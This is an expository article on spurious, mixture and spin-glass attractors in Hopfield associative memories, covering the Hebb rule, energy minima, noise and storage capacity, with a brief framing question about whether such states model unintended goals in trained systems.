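# Spurious and mixture attractors in associative memories, and whether they are a model of unintended goals

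## What is an associative memory, and which of its resting states are intended?

An associative memory is a device, or a mathematical model of one, that stores a set of items and returns a whole item when given part of it or a damaged copy. It is also called content-addressable memory because it finds an item by its content, whereas ordinary computer memory fetches whatever is stored at a given address. The best-known model is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It consists of two-valued units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that change one at a time until the network reaches a resting state, which it no longer leaves. The designer sets the connections between the units so that the chosen items become resting states.

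The same connections also create resting states that the designer did not choose. Physicists have studied these since the 1980s, usually calling them spurious states. They limit how well the memory works and appear in a theory of why people dream. They also seem at first to be a small example, one that can be fully analysed, of a trained system ending up with goals nobody gave it. Whether that comparison holds depends on how the states arise.

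### Recall from a part

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) illustrates associative memory with a bibliographic reference to a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier in *Physical Review*. A good associative memory should produce the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one should do so even from the misspelt "Vannier". Hopfield proposed that many physical systems already behave this way. If a system has several stable states and moves into whichever one it starts near, its starting state acts as partial knowledge of an item, and the stable state it reaches represents the complete item.

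His network has N neurons, each with two possible values. Hopfield wrote these as 0 and 1. Most later work uses −1 and +1, which makes the algebra cleaner. A list of the N current values is the state of the network, and a pattern is one of the states that the designer wants to store. A connection of strength wᵢⱼ joins each pair of neurons i and j, with the same strength in both directions. At random moments one neuron updates: it adds up the values of all the others, each multiplied by its connection,

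hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼSⱼ

and takes the value +1 if this input is above zero, −1 if it is below. Here Sⱼ is the current value of neuron j, and zero is the threshold.

The designer's only task is to choose the connections. Hopfield used a rule that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two brain cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. For P patterns, which the superscripts number, the Hebb rule is

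wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (ξᵢ¹ξⱼ¹ + ξᵢ²ξⱼ² + … + ξᵢᴾξⱼᴾ)

where ξᵢ¹ is the value of neuron i in pattern 1, and no neuron connects to itself. Each pattern in which two neurons agree adds a little to their connection, and each pattern in which they disagree takes the same amount away.

To check the rule with a single pattern, suppose the network is in a state that matches the pattern at more than half of its neurons. The input to neuron i is then its pattern value ξᵢ multiplied by a positive number, because the neurons with correct values outnumber those with wrong ones, so the neuron takes its correct value. Mehlig's textbook chapter *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* gives an example with four neurons and the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1), which the network restores from (−1, −1, −1, +1) in one round of updates. When the network stores several patterns, the other patterns add interference to the input, with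 a variance of about P/N if the patterns are random. The input keeps the correct sign as long as this interference stays small. Kleinfeld (2024), in *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience*, shows a network of 40,000 neurons holding 1,000 patterns that completes a partial 200-by-200-pixel image within a few updates per neuron.

Associative memories predate Hopfield's 1982 network. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) traces them back to Karl Steinbuch's "learning matrix" of the 1960s and a matrix memory that Teuvo Kohonen published in 1972. Kohonen's memory was linear: its output was a weighted sum of its inputs, with no threshold. Hopfield pointed out that if the cue is 60% of one stored input and 40% of another, a linear memory returns a 60/40 blend of the two outputs, which is generally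 meaningless. His network applies a threshold that forces every neuron to one of two values, and with high probability it will end in the first item alone. Thresholds do not rule out blends altogether, as the next section explains.

### Why the network must settle

Hopfield's most influential step was to assign a number, which he took over from the physics of magnets and which later writers call the energy, to every state of the network:

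E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ

The energy is low when neurons with positive connections agree and neurons with negative connections differ. It never rises as the network runs, which we can show by updating any neuron k. Because connections are the same in both directions, each pair occurs twice in the sum, and the part of E that involves neuron k is −Sₖhₖ. If the update leaves Sₖ as it was, E stays the same. If the update flips the neuron, its new value has the same sign as hₖ and its old value had the opposite sign, so this part of the energy goes from +|hₖ| to −|hₖ|, and E falls by 2|hₖ|.

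A network of N neurons has 2^N possible states. Each flip lowers the energy, so the network can never return to a state it has left and, because the number of states is finite, must eventually stop. It stops at a local minimum, a state where no single flip would lower the energy further. Such a state is an attractor, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network ends there. The University of Queensland's *The Hopfield Network* compares this to a drop of mercury on an uneven plastic sheet, which runs downhill and stops at a low point, though possibly not the lowest.

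The proof holds for any symmetric connections, whatever patterns they were meant to store, so the network will settle even if the designer didn't choose the state it settles in. The proof also requires the neurons to update one at a time. If two neurons with a positive connection and opposite values update at the same time, they will swap values forever. If the connection from one neuron to another differs from the connection back, even single updates can go on forever. For example, if neuron 1 always copies neuron 2 while neuron 2 always takes the opposite value to neuron 1, no state satisfies both.

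Connections between real nerve cells are not symmetric, so Hopfield tested how much symmetry matters. He gave 30 neurons random, asymmetric connections between −1 and 1 and started the network from random states. In 50 trials with one such set of connections, every run ended in one of two or three states. Occasionally a network alternated between two states, or wandered irregularly within a small neighbourhood of one state. This is why the usual definition of an attractor allows for a small set of states as well as a single one. According to Neuronal Dynamics' *Memory and Attractor Dynamics*, the idea of an energy landscape does not carry over to networks with asymmetric connections, but the idea of attractors still applies, even to more realistic models with spiking neurons.

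### Overlap, load and temperature

The usual measure of how close a state is to a pattern is the overlap,

m = (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢSᵢ

which is 1 when the two are identical, 0 when they agree at exactly half the neurons, and −1 when they differ everywhere. An overlap of 0.5 means agreement at three neurons out of four. Theorists usually draw patterns by the equivalent of coin flips, and two such patterns have an overlap close to zero if N is large. Hopfield's reason for random patterns was partly that efficiently coded information looks random, and partly that they represent ignorance about what a real memory holds.

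With the Hebb rule, the energy depends on the overlaps alone. Apart from a constant, as MIT's *Associative Memory and the Hopfield Model* derives,

E = −(N/2) × (m₁² + m₂² + … )

with one term for each stored pattern. A state with a large overlap with one pattern therefore has low energy, which is what the designer wants. The formula also leaves room for states with moderate overlaps with several patterns at once.

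The load, α, is the number of patterns divided by the number of neurons, P/N. Kleinfeld's demonstration has a load of 0.025. The load determines how much the patterns interfere with one another, and recall breaks down when the load exceeds the network's capacity.

Temperature represents random errors in updating. At temperature T, a neuron with input h takes the value +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h/T)), so its average value is tanh(h/T). At T = 0 the neuron always takes the sign of its input, as in the rule above. When a lightly loaded network is exactly on a pattern, every input has size 1, and at T = 0.5 about 2% of updates go wrong. Each error lowers the overlap, which weakens the inputs and makes further errors more likely. At T = 1 and above, the network cannot retain any pattern, however few the designer stored. Below T = 1, the network fluctuates around an attractor, and its energy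 sometimes rises, which can help it escape a shallow minimum.

### The designer's list

The designer of one of these networks lists the patterns to store, and the Hebb rule sets the connections from that list. An attractor at or very near a listed pattern is intended and is called a retrieval state, while one that is not near any single listed pattern is called a spurious attractor. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) uses the phrase "spurious, unintended memories". These definitions depend only on the list, not on whether an attractor is useful or serves some other purpose.

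Some listed patterns may fail to become attractors because interference from the other patterns makes them unstable. McAlister and colleagues call a pattern forgotten when the network does not hold it at all. They distinguish this from a pattern the network can only recognise, meaning that the network stays there if it starts there, but nearby states do not lead to it. The network may also have stable states that are not on the list.

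Researchers differ on how close a final state must be to a stored pattern to count as intended. *Quantitative Attractor Analysis of High-Capacity Kernel Hopfield Networks* (2025) applies the strictest rule, under which any final state that differs from every stored pattern, even at one neuron, is spurious. The choice of rule made no difference in that study's networks, because no spurious attractor turned up close to a stored pattern, but it did in Hopfield's own experiment.

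There is a sharper disagreement about reversed patterns. Flipping every neuron in a stable state also changes the sign of every input, so each neuron still agrees with its input and the flipped state is just as stable. This is exact for ±1 neurons with zero thresholds. The energy formula gives the same result, because overlaps of −1 and 1 have the same square. In Mehlig's four-neuron example, a network started at (−1, +1, −1, −1), which has three wrong values, settles into the exact reverse of the stored pattern.

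Under the Hebb rule, storing a pattern produces the same connections as storing its reverse, because the product ξᵢξⱼ does not change when both factors change sign. No one can therefore tell from the network which of the two the designer stored.

Mehlig classes reversed patterns as spurious, and so does Gustafsson's *Associative Memory Networks*, which groups them with everything else that a designer stores "inadvertently". UC San Diego's *Rate-based Recurrent Networks*, course notes that follow a standard textbook by Hertz, Krogh and Palmer, also lists them as spurious but calls them "not too troublesome". The notes suggest reserving one neuron as a sign bit and flipping all the others whenever it comes out as −1. Hopfield called the symmetry inessential and counted the reverses among the memories. His convention is better for most purposes, because a reversed pattern contains all the information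 in the original and one agreed bit recovers it. No such convention would turn another kind of spurious attractor into a listed pattern.

### Hopfield's count of random starts

The 1982 paper contains an early measurement of how often a network ends up where its designer intended. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 two-valued neurons, started it from random states, and recorded where each run ended. The network has just over a billion possible states, and the five patterns and their reverses are ten of them. About 85% of the runs ended in one of those ten. About 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning", and the other 5% in stable states very near a stored pattern.

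The success rate depends on which of the conventions above is used. If near misses and reverses both count, the network reached an intended state in about 90% of runs. If the final state has to be identical to a pattern or its reverse, the rate is 85%. If reverses also count as spurious, it is around 42%. Hopfield gave no breakdown, but the Hebb rule does not distinguish a pattern from its reverse, so each should account for half of the 85% on average over random patterns.

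The ten nominal states were also not equally easy to reach. An even split of the 85% would have given each 8.5% of the runs, but Hopfield found that their likelihoods varied by a factor of 20. The fraction of random starts that end in an attractor is called its accessibility, and being on the designer's list evidently does little to determine it. All five patterns entered the Hebb rule with the same weight, so the differences must come from how these particular patterns happen to overlap.

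Random starts are a hard test, because a random state of 30 neurons typically has an overlap of only about 0.18, positive or negative, with any given pattern. In ordinary use the cue is much closer to a memory. When Hopfield started a network of the same size from damaged copies of its memories, it reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time if at most five of the 30 values were wrong. With more errors the success rate fell smoothly, reaching 20% at 12 wrong values, which is twice the 10% expected by chance with ten states to land in. The network was also heavily loaded, since five patterns in 30 neurons is slightly more than the 0.15N at which Hopfield judged that recall errors become severe.

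Neither point explains the 10% of runs that ended in meaningless states. Those states were stable but not close to any of the five patterns or their reverses, although the connections had been computed from those five patterns alone.

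## Why does storing patterns also create mixtures of them?

The Hebb rule sums the connections for each pattern, so a state that partly resembles several patterns can fit the summed connections well enough to be stable. Several moderate overlaps can also give such a state a low energy, as we saw from the energy formula.

Low energy alone does not make a state stable. Stability is simplest to test in a network with few patterns and a very large number of neurons. In such a network, random patterns hardly interfere with one another and every stored pattern is stable, so overcrowding cannot explain any other attractors.

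### The majority vote of three patterns

One way to mix three random patterns is to add their values at each neuron and keep only the sign of the sum. Each value is +1 or −1, so the sum is never zero, and its sign is the value that the majority of the patterns have at that neuron.

There are eight possible combinations of signs at a neuron, and in a large network with random patterns each occurs at about an eighth of the neurons. Eight neurons with one combination each therefore represent the whole network:

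| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern 2 | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern 3 | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Sum | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Majority vote | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| Input | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The majority vote matches pattern 1 at six of the eight neurons and differs at neurons 4 and 5, where patterns 2 and 3 both have the other value. Its overlap with pattern 1 is therefore (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for patterns 2 and 3.

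To find the inputs, put the Hebb rule into the formula for a neuron's input. In a large network this gives

hᵢ = m₁ξᵢ¹ + m₂ξᵢ² + … + m_Pξᵢᴾ

so each pattern contributes its own value at the neuron, multiplied by the network's current overlap with that pattern. In the majority vote the three overlaps are all 1/2 and the overlaps with any other patterns are close to zero. The input is then half the sum in the table, which has the same sign as the majority vote at every neuron. No neuron changes, and the state is stable. Mehlig's lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) reach the same result by averaging over the eight combinations.

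The result holds even in a real network of eight neurons. No neuron connects to itself, so each neuron's input loses 3/8 of that neuron's own value. This leaves 1/8 at the six weakly held neurons, which is still enough to hold them. In a large network the correction is negligible.

The majority vote has an energy per neuron of −½ × (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) = −3/8, compared with −1/2 for a stored pattern. It is a shallower minimum than the patterns, so the network can get stuck there even though deeper minima exist.

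In a network that stores only these three patterns, the starting overlaps decide whether it recalls one pattern or settles into a mixture. Suppose that all three overlaps are positive and that m₁ is the largest. (A pattern with a negative overlap can be replaced by its reverse.) At three quarters of the neurons, pattern 1 has the same value as at least one of the others, and the input always has pattern 1's sign. At the remaining quarter, patterns 2 and 3 both differ from pattern 1, and the input has pattern 1's sign only if m₁ is greater than m₂ + m₃. If it is, the network recalls pattern 1. If m₁ is smaller than m₂ + m₃, the network settles into the majority vote. Later updates don't change the outcome, because each one moves the overlaps further in the direction they have already taken.

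A state with overlaps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 therefore ends in the mixture, although it is closest to pattern 1. The three overlaps of a random starting state behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, and the chance that one of them exceeds the other two combined, ignoring signs, is (6/π) × arcsin(1/3), or about 65%. The other 35% of random starts end in a mixture, even though the network stores only three patterns. Each pattern can enter a mixture as itself or reversed, which gives eight mixtures, and each mixture attracts about 4.4% of random starts. Each of the three patterns and their reverses attracts about 10.8%.

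### Why two patterns fail and three succeed

Hopfield was right that a threshold stops his network from blending two patterns. Two random patterns agree at about half the neurons, where a blend takes the shared value. At the rest, the two values sum to zero, so an even blend gives those neurons no input and nothing holds their values in place.

Suppose a fraction f of these tied neurons match pattern 1 and the rest match pattern 2. The overlaps are then f and 1 − f, and the energy per neuron is −½(f² + (1 − f)²). This energy is highest at f = 1/2, where it equals −1/4, and falls to −1/2 at f = 0 and f = 1, so the even blend is on a ridge between the two patterns. If slightly more than half of the tied neurons match pattern 1, all of them receive a small input towards pattern 1, and each one that changes to match it increases that input. Hopfield's cue of 60% of one item and 40% of another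 corresponds to f = 0.6, which is on the slope towards the first item. *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013) describes all mixtures of an even number of patterns in the standard model as saddle points, where the energy falls in some directions and rises in others.

A third pattern stabilizes the tied neurons. The majority vote of three patterns matches the blend of two wherever patterns 1 and 2 agree, and takes its value from pattern 3 wherever they differ. The input at those differing neurons now has magnitude 1/2 instead of zero, so a small shift towards pattern 1 or pattern 2 does not flip them.

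The same reasoning covers any odd number n of patterns. One pattern's value affects the majority vote at a neuron only when the other n − 1 are evenly split. Each pattern's overlap with the mixture is therefore the probability of an even split. For n = 3 this is the chance that two coin tosses differ, 1/2. For n = 5 it is the chance of exactly two heads in four tosses, 3/8. The input to each neuron is this overlap times the sum of the n patterns' values there. That sum is odd, so its size is at least 1, and the weakest input in the mixture equals the overlap in size.

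| Patterns in the mixture | Overlap with each, and weakest input | Energy per neuron | Number when 10 patterns are stored, with reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a stored pattern) | 1 | −0.500 | 20 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −0.375 | 960 |
| 5 | 3/8 | −0.352 | 8,064 |
| 7 | 5/16 | −0.342 | 15,360 |
| 9 | 35/128 | −0.336 | 5,120 |

Larger mixtures are shallower and their weakest inputs are smaller, so interference destroys them at lower loads. The variance of the interference grows in proportion to the load, so a state whose weakest input is half as large should tolerate about a quarter of the load. Gayrard's *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* proves results with exactly this ratio. As the number of neurons N grows, a given pattern is sure to be stable at every neuron if the network stores up to about N/(4 ln N) patterns, and a given three-pattern mixture is sure to be stable up to N/(16 ln N). For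 10,000 neurons, these expressions come to about 270 and 68 patterns.

Patterns with blanks give further evidence that ties cause the instability. *Associative networks with diluted patterns* (2014) analyses patterns in which some neurons have the value 0, meaning that the pattern does not specify them. A mixture of three patterns can then tie too, because a blank in one may leave the other two opposed. The paper finds that at low temperature, equal mixtures of any number of patterns, odd or even, become unstable. It confirms the standard result that without blanks, at zero temperature, all mixtures of an odd number of patterns are attractors and all mixtures of an even number are unstable. Blanks also make the individual patterns unstable, because a neuron left blank by one pattern gets no input from it and takes a value from another.

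Mixtures also depend on the neurons having only two values. *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) studies networks in which each neuron is an arrow that can point in any direction in a space of several dimensions. In simulations with 16 dimensions, the network started either exactly on a mixture of three patterns or in a state that partly resembled the mixture. It moved towards the mixture in the first step but always ended in one of the three patterns. A likely reason is that an arrow can turn slightly in response to a small shift towards one pattern, and the shift can then build up. A two-valued neuron does not respond until its input changes sign.

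### How many mixtures there are

With 10 stored patterns, there are 120 ways to choose three. Each of the three can enter the mixture as itself or reversed, which gives 8 versions of each choice and 960 three-pattern mixtures in total. Half of these are the reverses of the other half, so there are 480 if a state and its reverse count as the same memory.

For all odd mixtures together, note that each of the P patterns can enter as itself, enter reversed or stay out, which gives 3ᴾ combinations. Those with an odd number of patterns number

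(3ᴾ − (−1)ᴾ)/2

and this total includes the patterns and their reverses, as mixtures of one. For P = 10 it is 29,524, of which 20 are intended. Each additional pattern adds two intended states and roughly triples the total. *Bistable Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit* gives the same order of growth, 3ᴾ, for the standard network.

The formula counts only equal mixtures, which resemble each of their patterns to the same degree, but there are also unequal ones. The simplest matches two patterns on the half of the neurons where they agree, and follows the majority vote of three others on the half where they differ. Its overlap is 1/2 with each of the two main patterns and 1/4 with each of the other three. Where the two main patterns agree, they contribute an input of 1, and the other three can subtract at most 3/4. Where the two differ, their inputs cancel, and the other three supply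 an input of at least 1/4 in the direction of their majority. No neuron changes, so this state is also stable.

Unequal mixtures soon outnumber equal ones. With five stored patterns, there are 10 ways to choose the two main ones and 32 ways to assign signs, which gives 320 unequal mixtures of this type, compared with 112 equal mixtures and 10 intended states. Gayrard describes a family of such states, built by using one group of patterns to break the ties left by another. She proves that they are stable if the network is large and the load low enough, and that for any fixed n the number of mixtures of n patterns grows like Pⁿ. Doubling the number of stored patterns therefore gives roughly eight times as many mixtures of three. She also conjectures that her family contains every attractor with a lasting overlap with a limited number of patterns. This is unproved, but the family includes all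 the minima found numerically so far. All the mixtures in her family have energies per neuron between −1/2 and about −1/π (−0.32).

These numbers do not apply directly to Hopfield's experiment, which stored five patterns in 30 neurons. The signs of five patterns can combine in 32 ways at each neuron, so 30 neurons cannot include every combination, and at that load interference would make many of the mixtures unstable. The mixtures that remained stable are still a plausible explanation for the 10% of runs that ended in states with no obvious meaning.

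Mixtures can appear without any chance resemblance between the stored patterns, so a designer cannot reliably avoid them by choosing dissimilar patterns. Bruck and Roychowdhury (1990) show in *On the number of spurious memories in the Hopfield model* that the Hebb rule, which they call the outer-product method, can produce a number of spurious states exponential in the number of stored patterns even when the patterns are orthogonal. Every pair of orthogonal patterns has an overlap of exactly zero, so the patterns do not interfere with one another.

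The three patterns in the eight-neuron table are an example, because each pair agrees at exactly four neurons. The same construction works for any number of patterns if the network has one neuron for each combination of signs across the patterns. Ten patterns then need 1,024 neurons, so the load is just under 0.01. All ten patterns are orthogonal and stable, but the network also has 29,504 equal mixtures. Subtracting each neuron's connection to itself lowers the inputs by only about 0.01, far less than the 0.27 that keeps the weakest of these mixtures stable. Choosing dissimilar patterns therefore keeps the intended states stable but does not remove the mixtures.

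### How noise removes them

All of this applies at zero temperature. In *Spin-glass models of neural networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) worked out what happens at other temperatures for a fixed number of patterns and an unlimited number of neurons. They used the statistical mechanics of disordered magnets, treating each pattern as an arrangement of the atoms' magnetic directions. They analysed Hopfield's model, in which neurons update one at a time, and an earlier model by William Little, in which they all update together. Below the critical temperature (T = 1 in the units used here), the two models have the same long-term behaviour.

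The network then has 2P ground states, or states of lowest energy, each matching one stored pattern or its reverse. These are the only attractors from the critical temperature down to about 0.46 of it. Below that, mixtures of the patterns also become stable. Amit and his co-authors call these mixtures metastable because they are stable but don't have the lowest energy.

We can recover the threshold from the three-pattern mixture. At temperature T a neuron's average value is tanh(h/T). Averaging over the eight combinations of signs, the mixture's overlap m with each pattern must satisfy

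m = ¼ tanh(3m/T) + ¼ tanh(m/T)

which gives m = 1/2 at T = 0, as before, and slightly less as the temperature rises. Now suppose that the overlap with pattern 1 rises a little and the overlap with pattern 2 falls by the same amount. Only the neurons where patterns 1 and 2 differ respond, and pattern 3 alone is holding those in place, with an input of size m. The calculation shows that each round of updates multiplies the difference by

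(1 − tanh²(m/T))/T

At T = 0.4 this factor is about 0.86, so the difference dies away and the mixture recovers. At T = 0.5 it is about 1.07, so the difference grows until the network reaches one of the patterns. The factor equals 1 at T ≈ 0.46. Noise removes the mixture because it weakens pattern 3's influence on the neurons where the other two patterns disagree. At zero temperature, a small difference had no effect on those neurons.

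Removing mixtures this way reduces accuracy only slightly. At T = 0.5 the network's overlap with a recalled pattern is about 0.96. If the designer then lowers the temperature, the network stays near the pattern it found and the remaining errors disappear. Running the network warm and then cooling it therefore avoids mixtures without changing the connections. Unequal mixtures are even easier to remove, because for random patterns they exist only close to zero temperature. However, the temperature range from 0.46 to 1 applies to a small number of patterns, and a fuller memory has other unintended states besides mixtures.

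### Patterns that resemble each other

The best-known example of a mixture predates this analysis by two years. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, describe a class of spurious states that in their simplest form come from three memories. They give an example on 16 neurons and then an analogy in which the first eight neurons represent a person's name and the other eight a colour:

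| | Name | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Walter, white | ++++−−−− | ++−+−+−− |
| Walter, black | ++++−−−− | −−+−+−++ |
| Harold, grey | ++−−++−− | +−−++−−+ |
| Spurious: Walter, grey | ++++−−−− | +−−++−−+ |

The network was never given the combination "Walter, grey". The table shows that it is a majority vote of three memories, though the 1983 paper does not describe it that way. In the name half, two of the three memories have Walter's code, so Walter's value wins at every neuron. In the colour half, the codes for white and black are opposites and cancel at every neuron, so the code for grey decides the result. Grey agrees with white at four of the eight neurons and with black at the other four, which is how the paper represents a colour that resembles both equally.

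The example is also the eight-neuron table in another order, with each of the eight sign combinations occurring exactly twice among the 16 neurons. The three memories are orthogonal, and the spurious state has an overlap of 1/2 with each. The network has not drawn a conclusion about Walter, and Hopfield and colleagues point out that the result is not even a chain of associations, in which A leads to B and B to C. They call such states "illogical" associations that might still seem plausible, because they reflect correlations in the structure of the memories.

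According to the paper, "Walter, grey" becomes more stable if the codes for the two names are weakly correlated, as "Harold" and "Harry" might be. If the overlap between the two name codes is c, the spurious state still has an overlap of 1/2 with each of the Walter memories, but its overlap with "Harold, grey" rises to (1 + c)/2. By the energy formula, raising c from 0 to 0.2 lowers the spurious state's energy per neuron from −0.375 to −0.43, while the energy of "Walter, white" barely changes, from −0.5 to −0.505.

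At c = 0.5 the two energies are equal, at about −0.53, and above that the unintended state has lower energy than two of the three stored memories. The result that the stored patterns have the lowest energies therefore depends on the patterns being random. Greater similarity between the names does weaken the spurious state in one respect, because the input at neurons where the names differ falls to (1 − c)/2. At c = 1 the names are identical, and "Walter, grey" is the third memory.

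## What happens to the unintended states as the memory fills?

Mixtures appear with as few as three stored patterns, but a useful memory stores far more. Once the number of patterns P grows in proportion to the number of neurons N, the interference between patterns no longer averages out. It degrades the intended states and creates a new kind of unintended state.

### Interference as noise

When the network is exactly in pattern 1, neuron i keeps its value if its input multiplied by its correct value, ξᵢ¹, is above zero. Pattern 1's own share of the connections contributes (N − 1)/N to this product, which is almost exactly 1. Each of the other P − 1 patterns contributes a sum of N − 1 terms, each +1/N or −1/N with equal probability. These (P − 1)(N − 1) terms each have a variance of 1/N², so the variance of the total interference is very close to P/N, which is the load, α. Kleinfeld (2005)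 derives this line by line in *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall*.

A sum of so many small terms follows a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and standard deviation √α. The neuron flips if the interference falls below −1, and the probability of that is

½ erfc(1/√(2α))

where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard measure of how much of a normal distribution lies in its tails. (Kleinfeld's formula is twice as large because it counts both tails, but interference that pushes a neuron towards its correct value does no harm.)

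At a load of 0.10, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.316. The interference has to be 3.2 standard deviations from its mean to flip a neuron, which happens at about 0.08% of neurons. At a load of 0.138, the standard deviation is 0.371 and about 0.36% of neurons flip. In a network of 10,000 neurons, that means 8 wrong neurons at the lower load and 36 at the higher.

On this estimate, recall should worsen gradually as the memory fills. Even at a load of 0.276, twice the second figure, about 97% of neurons would still be correct, but real networks at that load recall nothing useful.

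### Why recall collapses all at once

The estimate covers only the first flips, which change the inputs to all the other neurons. The overlap with pattern 1 falls below 1, which weakens the signal that holds the correct values in place. The interference also grows. Neurons flip where the other patterns together pull hardest against pattern 1, so each flip raises the network's overlaps with those patterns and strengthens their pull on the remaining neurons.

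Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where this feedback comes to rest. Let m be the overlap with the recalled pattern and σ the standard deviation of the interference. At zero temperature their equations can be written as

m = erf(m/(σ√2))

σ = √α + √(2/π) × e^(−m²/(2σ²))

where erf is 1 − erfc. The first equation repeats the flip calculation, with a signal of m instead of 1 and noise of σ instead of √α. The second starts from the raw interference √α and adds the feedback, which depends on how many neurons have inputs so close to zero that a small push flips them.

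Solving the two equations together gives the errors that remain after the network has settled:

| Load | Neurons that flip at first | Neurons wrong after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| 0.12 | 0.19% | 0.34% |
| 0.138 | 0.36% | 1.6% |

Up to a load of 0.10, the feedback has little effect on the number of errors. At 0.138 it more than quadruples them, and at slightly higher loads the errors keep growing.

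The reason for the sudden end is easier to see if we combine the two equations into one. With y = m/(σ√2), they become

√α = erf(y)/(y√2) − √(2/π) × e^(−y²)

The right-hand side rises from zero, peaks at about 0.371 when y is about 1.51, and falls back towards zero. Squaring the peak gives the largest load for which the equations have a solution with m above zero. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, derived the same formula by a different method and calculated this load as α = 0.137906.

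Every load below the peak gives two solutions. At a load of 0.10 their overlaps are 0.998 and 0.86, and only the larger is stable. As the load rises, the two solutions move towards each other, and at the peak they meet at an overlap of 0.967. Above the peak the only solution is m = 0, which means no resemblance, so the overlap drops from 0.967 to 0 without taking the values in between.

All the patterns fail together because each faces interference of the same strength. *Neural Networks*, a lecture text, describes a sudden breakdown of the whole memory at this load. A Hebbian network that stores one pattern too many loses nearly all its patterns, not just the oldest or weakest.

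Simulations show a slightly less complete collapse. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky's longer paper, *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), reports that networks above the limit still end with some overlap with the stored pattern, but with too many errors for meaningful recall. The 1985 paper had anticipated that states resembling a pattern, and stable against any single flip, may still exist above the limit. At any temperature above zero, however, they decay much faster than true retrieval states.

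### States that resemble no pattern

A network that can no longer recall its stored patterns still settles into a state, but that state does not substantially resemble any one of them. Physicists call such states spin-glass states, after spin glasses, which are disordered magnets whose atoms' magnetic directions freeze into an irregular arrangement.

Conflicting connections produce the disorder. Suppose the connections between neurons A and B and between B and C are positive, and the one between A and C is negative. No choice of values for the three neurons satisfies all three connections. In a network that stores many patterns, such conflicts occur throughout, and a very large number of different states, each satisfying only some of the connections, have about the same low energy.

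It may seem odd that a state unlike any pattern can have low energy, since the Hebb rule gives low energy to states that overlap with patterns. It has a small overlap with every pattern at once. Including the constant left out of the earlier formula, the energy per neuron is

α/2 − ½(m₁² + m₂² + … )

A network of 10,000 neurons that stores 1,000 patterns has a load of 0.10. A random state has an overlap of about 0.01, positive or negative, with each pattern. The squares of these overlaps add up to about 0.1, and the energy per neuron is zero. In a spin-glass state, according to the 1985 equations, the typical overlap is about 0.035, which means that the state agrees with a pattern at 51.8% of neurons instead of 50%. The squares of all 1,000 overlaps now add up to about 1.24, and the energy per neuron is −0.57. This is lower than the energy of a stored pattern, which has one overlap of 1 and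 an energy per neuron of −0.50.

The general formula for the spin-glass energy per neuron is −1/π − √(2α/π), which falls steadily as the load rises, while the energy of a retrieval state barely changes:

| Load | Energy of a retrieval state | Energy of spin-glass states | Deepest minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.500 | −0.431 | the patterns |
| 0.05 | −0.500 | −0.497 | the patterns, narrowly |
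| 0.10 | −0.500 | −0.571 | spin-glass states |
| 0.138 | −0.501 | −0.615 | spin-glass states |
| above 0.138 | none exists | below −0.615 | spin-glass states |

As the load approaches zero, the formula gives an energy of −1/π, the same as for a mixture of infinitely many patterns. Amit and colleagues take this as a sign that mixtures become spin-glass states as the number of patterns mixed grows without limit. Mixtures of a few patterns disappear early as the memory fills. Even the most robust, those of three patterns, are stable only below a load of about 0.03, roughly a quarter of the 0.138 at which the patterns themselves fail. Filling the memory therefore removes the unintended states whose component patterns an observer could identify. It leaves the spin-glass states, which have no identifiable components and which the 1985 paper calls "truly 'spurious.'"

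### A memory that works while its best states are unintended

The table shows three ranges at zero temperature. Below a load of about 0.05, the retrieval states are the deepest minima and the spin-glass states lie higher. Between about 0.05 and 0.138, the retrieval states are still stable and match their patterns at more than 98% of neurons, but the spin-glass states are deeper. Above 0.138, only spurious states remain. The 1985 paper puts the first boundary at 0.051 and predicts that a more exact treatment would move it slightly upwards.

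In the middle range, a designer who tested the memory with damaged copies of patterns would find little wrong, even though the states with the lowest energy are all ones that nobody chose. The network doesn't leave the patterns for these deeper states because it stops at the first local minimum it reaches. Amit and colleagues calculated that the barriers between a retrieval state and the spin-glass states grow in proportion to N, so moderate random error in the updates will practically never carry a large network across them.

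Recall in this range therefore depends on where the network starts and on the shape of the energy landscape nearby. The stored patterns don't need to have the lowest energy overall. A more powerful search for low energy would make recall worse, because it would find the spin-glass states, which have lower energy.

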